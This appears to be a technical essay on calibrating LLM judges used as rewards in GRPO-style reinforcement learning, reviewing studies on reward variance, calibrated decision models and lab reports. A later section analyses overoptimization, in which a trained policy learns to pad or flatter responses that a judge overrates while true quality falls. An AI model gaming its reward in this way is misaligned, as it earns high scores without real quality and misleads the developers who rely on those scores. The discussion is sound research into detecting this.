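Errors that differ between responses to the same prompt affect the advantages in every version of GRPO, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify them. Suppose eight responses are equally good, with a true share of 0.70, but the judge scores the four longest 0.02 too high. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the long responses get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. The advantages would be the same if four responses had a share of 0.90 and the other four 0.30. Without the division, they would be ±0.01 in the first case and ±0.30 in the second.

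Leaving out the division makes training more sensitive to the judge's scale, but it also keeps small differences in reward small. This helps when the judge's probabilities are well calibrated, because responses it can't distinguish get nearly equal rewards and the policy hardly changes.

### Methods that use only the order

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing distortion doesn't change the choice, and the judge in the table above would still pick A. The judge does need good resolution among responses to the same prompt, which Landesberg found can be poor even when the scores correlate well overall.

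Some reinforcement learning methods also reduce the judge's output to a ranking. *RankBuffer* describes three of them as baselines. Pairwise Rank compares every pair of responses, which takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight, and sorts the responses by win rate. Tournament-GRPO runs three shuffled knockout tournaments, which take 21 comparisons for the same group. ArenaRL compares each response with the first one the policy wrote, then runs a single seeded tournament.

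If the judge gives only a winner for each comparison, it makes no difference whether it would have reported a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. But a rank doesn't show how much better one response is than the next. Eight nearly identical responses get the same spread of ranks as eight very different ones, so rank rewards share the problem of the 0.02 length bonus. They also depend entirely on verdicts, which order bias can flip. *RankBuffer* randomizes the order of the responses in all its ranking baselines, which stops the bias from consistently favoring one response but leaves the individual verdicts noisy.

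### A perfect ranking can still train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy-gradient training needs a reward model that both ranks responses correctly and gives sufficiently different rewards to the responses the policy is likely to write. They measure how much the rewards differ with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random responses to the same prompt.

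If the variance is low, the slope of the training objective is close to zero, and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the one used for training.

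A reward model can rank every pair correctly while its rewards have almost no variance, if it gives nearly the same reward to all the common responses. Razin and colleagues proved, for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response, that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow. They also proved that a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise the true reward quickly by giving one good response a much higher reward than all the others.

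They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the reward model ArmoRM in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also built one that ranked every pair correctly but separated the responses poorly. They put all the rewards on a common scale. The table shows a selection.

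| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM, which was itself the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy (measured on both kinds of response) had the highest correlation, at 0.94.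 These correlations come from a handful of reward functions, one of them built to have low variance, so their exact sizes mean little.

Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward for every policy. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much.

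In the group of four responses above, the overconfident judge's rewards have a variance of 0.130, compared with 0.046 for the true shares. Recalibrating the judge would therefore slow training at a given learning rate, and a developer who compared short runs might conclude that calibration had made the judge worse. Razin and colleagues trained with RLOO, which subtracts an average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Much of the difference in training speed should disappear with standard GRPO, which does divide by it, or with a higher learning rate.

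Reward variance also depends on the policy. A judge may give clearly different rewards to a weak model's responses but nearly equal rewards to a stronger model's, so testing the judge with one policy doesn't establish how well it will train another.

### A calibrated judge tested in training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether a better calibrated judge trains a better policy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to solve math problems and changed only the reward between runs.

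Both of Agnihotri and Kapoor's LLM judges come from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One is an ordinary token-probability judge. The other, which they call a decision model, has further training and a separate output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of named options. Each judge assesses whether the final answer to a problem is correct, without seeing the reference answer. The researchers averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied Platt scaling. They fitted its slope a and intercept b on 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models and kept them fixed during training. (The paper's summary mentions about a hundred labels, the number used in most of its offline tests.) For the decision model, the fit was a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, so its log odds needed a downward shift but almost no rescaling. For the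 token-probability judge, it was a = 0.72 and b = −0.80, which turns a raw 0.95 into 0.79.

An intercept is legitimate here, because the judge assesses single answers rather than pairs.

The policy trained on 5,584 problems for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the probabilities could affect training. One further run used the answer key as the reward, and another used a coin flip. The coin flip was necessary because earlier research had found that some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, and the quality of each judge's probabilities on the answers the policy wrote during training.

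| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | ECE during training | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 72.2% | – | – |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | – | – |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

The decision model trained the policy about as well as the answer key did, even though it never sees the reference answers. But halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the policy. The policies trained with the two judges differed by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1, p = 0.16), and halfway through training the token-probability judge's policy was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%. Scoring the same saved model twice could change its measured accuracy by about a point.

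Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge could provide much useful signal there. They make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

Another possible reason lies in GRPO's arithmetic. The token-probability judge's average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, and the decision model's was 0.04 to 0.06 below. These gaps make up most of each judge's ECE. GRPO subtracts the mean reward for each problem, so the error cancels to the extent that a judge underrates all the answers to a problem equally. Underrating only the correct answers shrinks the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which slows training, but the policy still moves in the right direction.

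GRPO can use the ranking within a group, and the two judges differed less in this ranking. When only one of the eight answers was correct, the decision model ranked it first 59% of the time and the token-probability judge 52%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Over all the answers, a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.956 for the decision model and 0.943 for the token-probability judge.

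The decision model was better at ranking and better calibrated, so even a clear win for its policy wouldn't have shown that calibration was the cause. Testing that would take two runs with the same judge, one with its raw probabilities and one with the corrected ones.

The study has other limits. It trained one small policy, only on mathematics, with one random seed per reward. The researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the decision model. The judge is about 15 times the size of the policy, so some of the gain may depend on the judge being stronger than the policy. The rewards are probabilities that an answer is correct, so the results don't show how well either judge would estimate the share of people who prefer a response.

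### Hard problems and a stale intercept

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The decision model became overconfident on these problems, with an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

The fixed intercept probably explains part of the change. About 36% of the answers used to fit it were correct. The same map gave probabilities that were too low on the full training set, where the policy solved most problems at least half the time, and too high on the hard problems, where 83% of answers were wrong. Afrin and Shihab found the same weakness in Platt scaling when they moved maps between domains.

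For these problems, the reward also included partial credit. If r is the judge's probability that the answer is correct, and g is its estimate of the fraction of the solution that comes before the first error, the reward was

r + (1 − r) · 0.5 · g.

The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the answer key. A third policy, which got full credit from the answer key for correct answers and partial credit from the judge for the rest, scored 75.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the policy trained without the answer key learned more slowly on the training problems.

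Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence. Correct answers got an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the one between the answer key's rewards of 1 and 0. But a good part of that 0.41 is deliberate, since a wrong answer with g = 0.5 would earn 0.25 even if the judge were certain it was wrong.

They propose recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. This would fix the average probability but might not help the policy. Suppose the judge gives a typical correct answer 0.60 and a typical wrong one 0.20. Subtracting 0.8 from the log odds lowers these to 0.40 and 0.10, which improves calibration if most answers are wrong but narrows the difference between right and wrong from 0.40 to 0.30. The judge already gave only 65% of the correct answers a probability above one half. Recalibration would widen the difference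 only if the new fit also had a steeper slope. Otherwise, training the policy would require a judge that recognizes correct answers better.

On each of four other kinds of question, a calibration fitted on mathematics lowered the decision model's ECE but raised the token-probability judge's, which went from 0.20 to 0.30 on tests of instruction following. Code was difficult for both judges. Of the coding answers to which the decision model gave a raw probability above 0.9, only 74% passed, perhaps because a judge that can't run the code misses the cases in which it fails. Fitting on a hundred labeled coding answers reduced the decision model's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

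### A reward model that predicted 0.90 and got 0.47

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. It assigned answers an average probability of 0.90, but only 47% of them were correct. Two features of the test make this gap a poor measure of how well the model's preference probabilities are calibrated.

First, the 0.90 is the logistic function of a single score, so it depends on the score's arbitrary zero point. Second, the labels record whether each answer was correct, but the comparisons used to train a reward model don't show what fraction of answers are correct or what fraction people would accept.

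Fitting an intercept and a slope on 100 labels reduced the reward model's ECE on these answers from 0.455 to 0.073, so most of the error came from the arbitrary zero and scale of its scores. The reward model was still worse than the decision model at telling correct answers from wrong ones. On RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs, the reward model did better, with half the decision model's Brier score.

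In GRPO, the arbitrary zero of the scores cancels if the reward is the raw score, but not if it is the logistic function of the score, σ(r). For the earlier example scores of 3.00 and 2.15, subtracting 3 from both widens the difference between their σ(r) rewards from 0.06 to 0.20. The preference probability stays at 0.70, but the training signal becomes more than three times as strong if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

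### How training finds the responses that a judge overrates

A calibration test measures the judge on responses the policy wrote at the time of the test, but training changes what the policy writes. Suppose a judge gives a probability above 0.99 to one response in a thousand, and only half of those responses are correct. This adds about 0.0005 to the ECE, too little to notice. If training changes the policy until 60% of its responses are of this kind, the same error adds about 0.29.

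In principle, the error at each reward level doesn't have to get worse during training. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), so two responses to the same prompt with the same reward keep their relative frequencies. Among the responses to that prompt that score 0.99, the same fraction deserve that score as before. But the policy now mostly produces responses at reward levels for which the developer had almost no test data, and the judge's largest overestimates are concentrated among its highest scores.

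Real training can also change the mix of responses that receive a given score. Suppose the responses that score 0.90 include nine sound ones, with a true share of 0.95, for every padded one, with a true share of 0.45. Their average true share is 0.90, so the judge is calibrated at that score. If padding is easier to learn than being right, the policy may start padding its weaker responses until half of those that score 0.90 are padded. Their average true share is then only 0.70, though the judge still scores them 0.90.

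Researchers call the result overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained other reward models to imitate it, trained policies against the imitations, and tracked the gold reward.

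The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where the constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and on its training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain is gone by d = e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far in d and 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. A developer who watches only the proxy reward sees steady progress the whole way.

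According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but yielded no explicit law for its effect, so we can't use them to calculate how many more comparisons would move the peak to a given distance.

DPO and similar methods are also prone to overoptimization, although they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes their win rates as judged by GPT-4. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. Correcting the objective for response length didn't stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse, so length evidently isn't the only weakness that training exploits.

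These curves track average rewards rather than calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured ECE during training, and they found no earlier study that had measured a reward's calibration on the policy's own samples during reinforcement learning. Their result is reassuring but limited. On the full training set, the decision model's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed nearly constant for 100 steps. On the hard problems, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%.

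But 100 steps is a short run. It used 25,600 training samples, whereas the disagreement between Bai and colleagues' two preference models appeared only after about 150,000. Mathematics also offers fewer ways than chat to earn reward through flattery, because a polished solution with the wrong answer is still wrong.

A developer can repeat this measurement in any domain where fresh labels are available. Labeling a random sample of the current policy's responses gives the ECE, but it makes sense to label extra responses with the highest rewards, since training pushes the policy toward them. If the judge's probabilities for these responses have become too high by different amounts, a new recalibration map won't be enough.

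### What the laboratories report

Large developers now use LLM judges as rewards for tasks without a checkable answer, but their reports contain little about calibration. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that used its own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. Taking the majority of six votes raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. Accuracy measures how often the verdict is right, but a vote share of five out of six could still be far from the share of people who agree with the verdict.

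In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialist models with GRPO and dropped conventional reward models that output a single score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself grades responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek credits this design with "highly robust scoring" and says it needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. The paper's account of the method gives no calibration figures.

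Training the judge together with the policy makes calibration harder to maintain. A recalibration map fitted before training is out of date a few hundred steps later because the judge has changed. The policy and the judge also share weights, so the error that led the model to write a bad response may also lead it to give that response a high reward.

Moonshot AI's reports are similar, according to Agnihotri and Kapoor's review. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a reward in which the model uses rubrics to compare pairs of its own responses, and leaves better handling of calibrated uncertainty to future work. For *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the judge is an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the responses in a tournament of two-way comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no statement in either report, or in DeepSeek-V4's, of whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

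The omission is easier to defend for a tournament, because overconfidence doesn't affect a reward that depends only on winners. The useful figures to publish would be the judge's accuracy on close pairs and how often its verdict changes when the responses swap places. When a judge grades each response on a scale, as in DeepSeek-V4, the size of the grade can affect training. A published comparison with human votes on the policy's own responses would show whether the sizes of the grades reflect human preferences.
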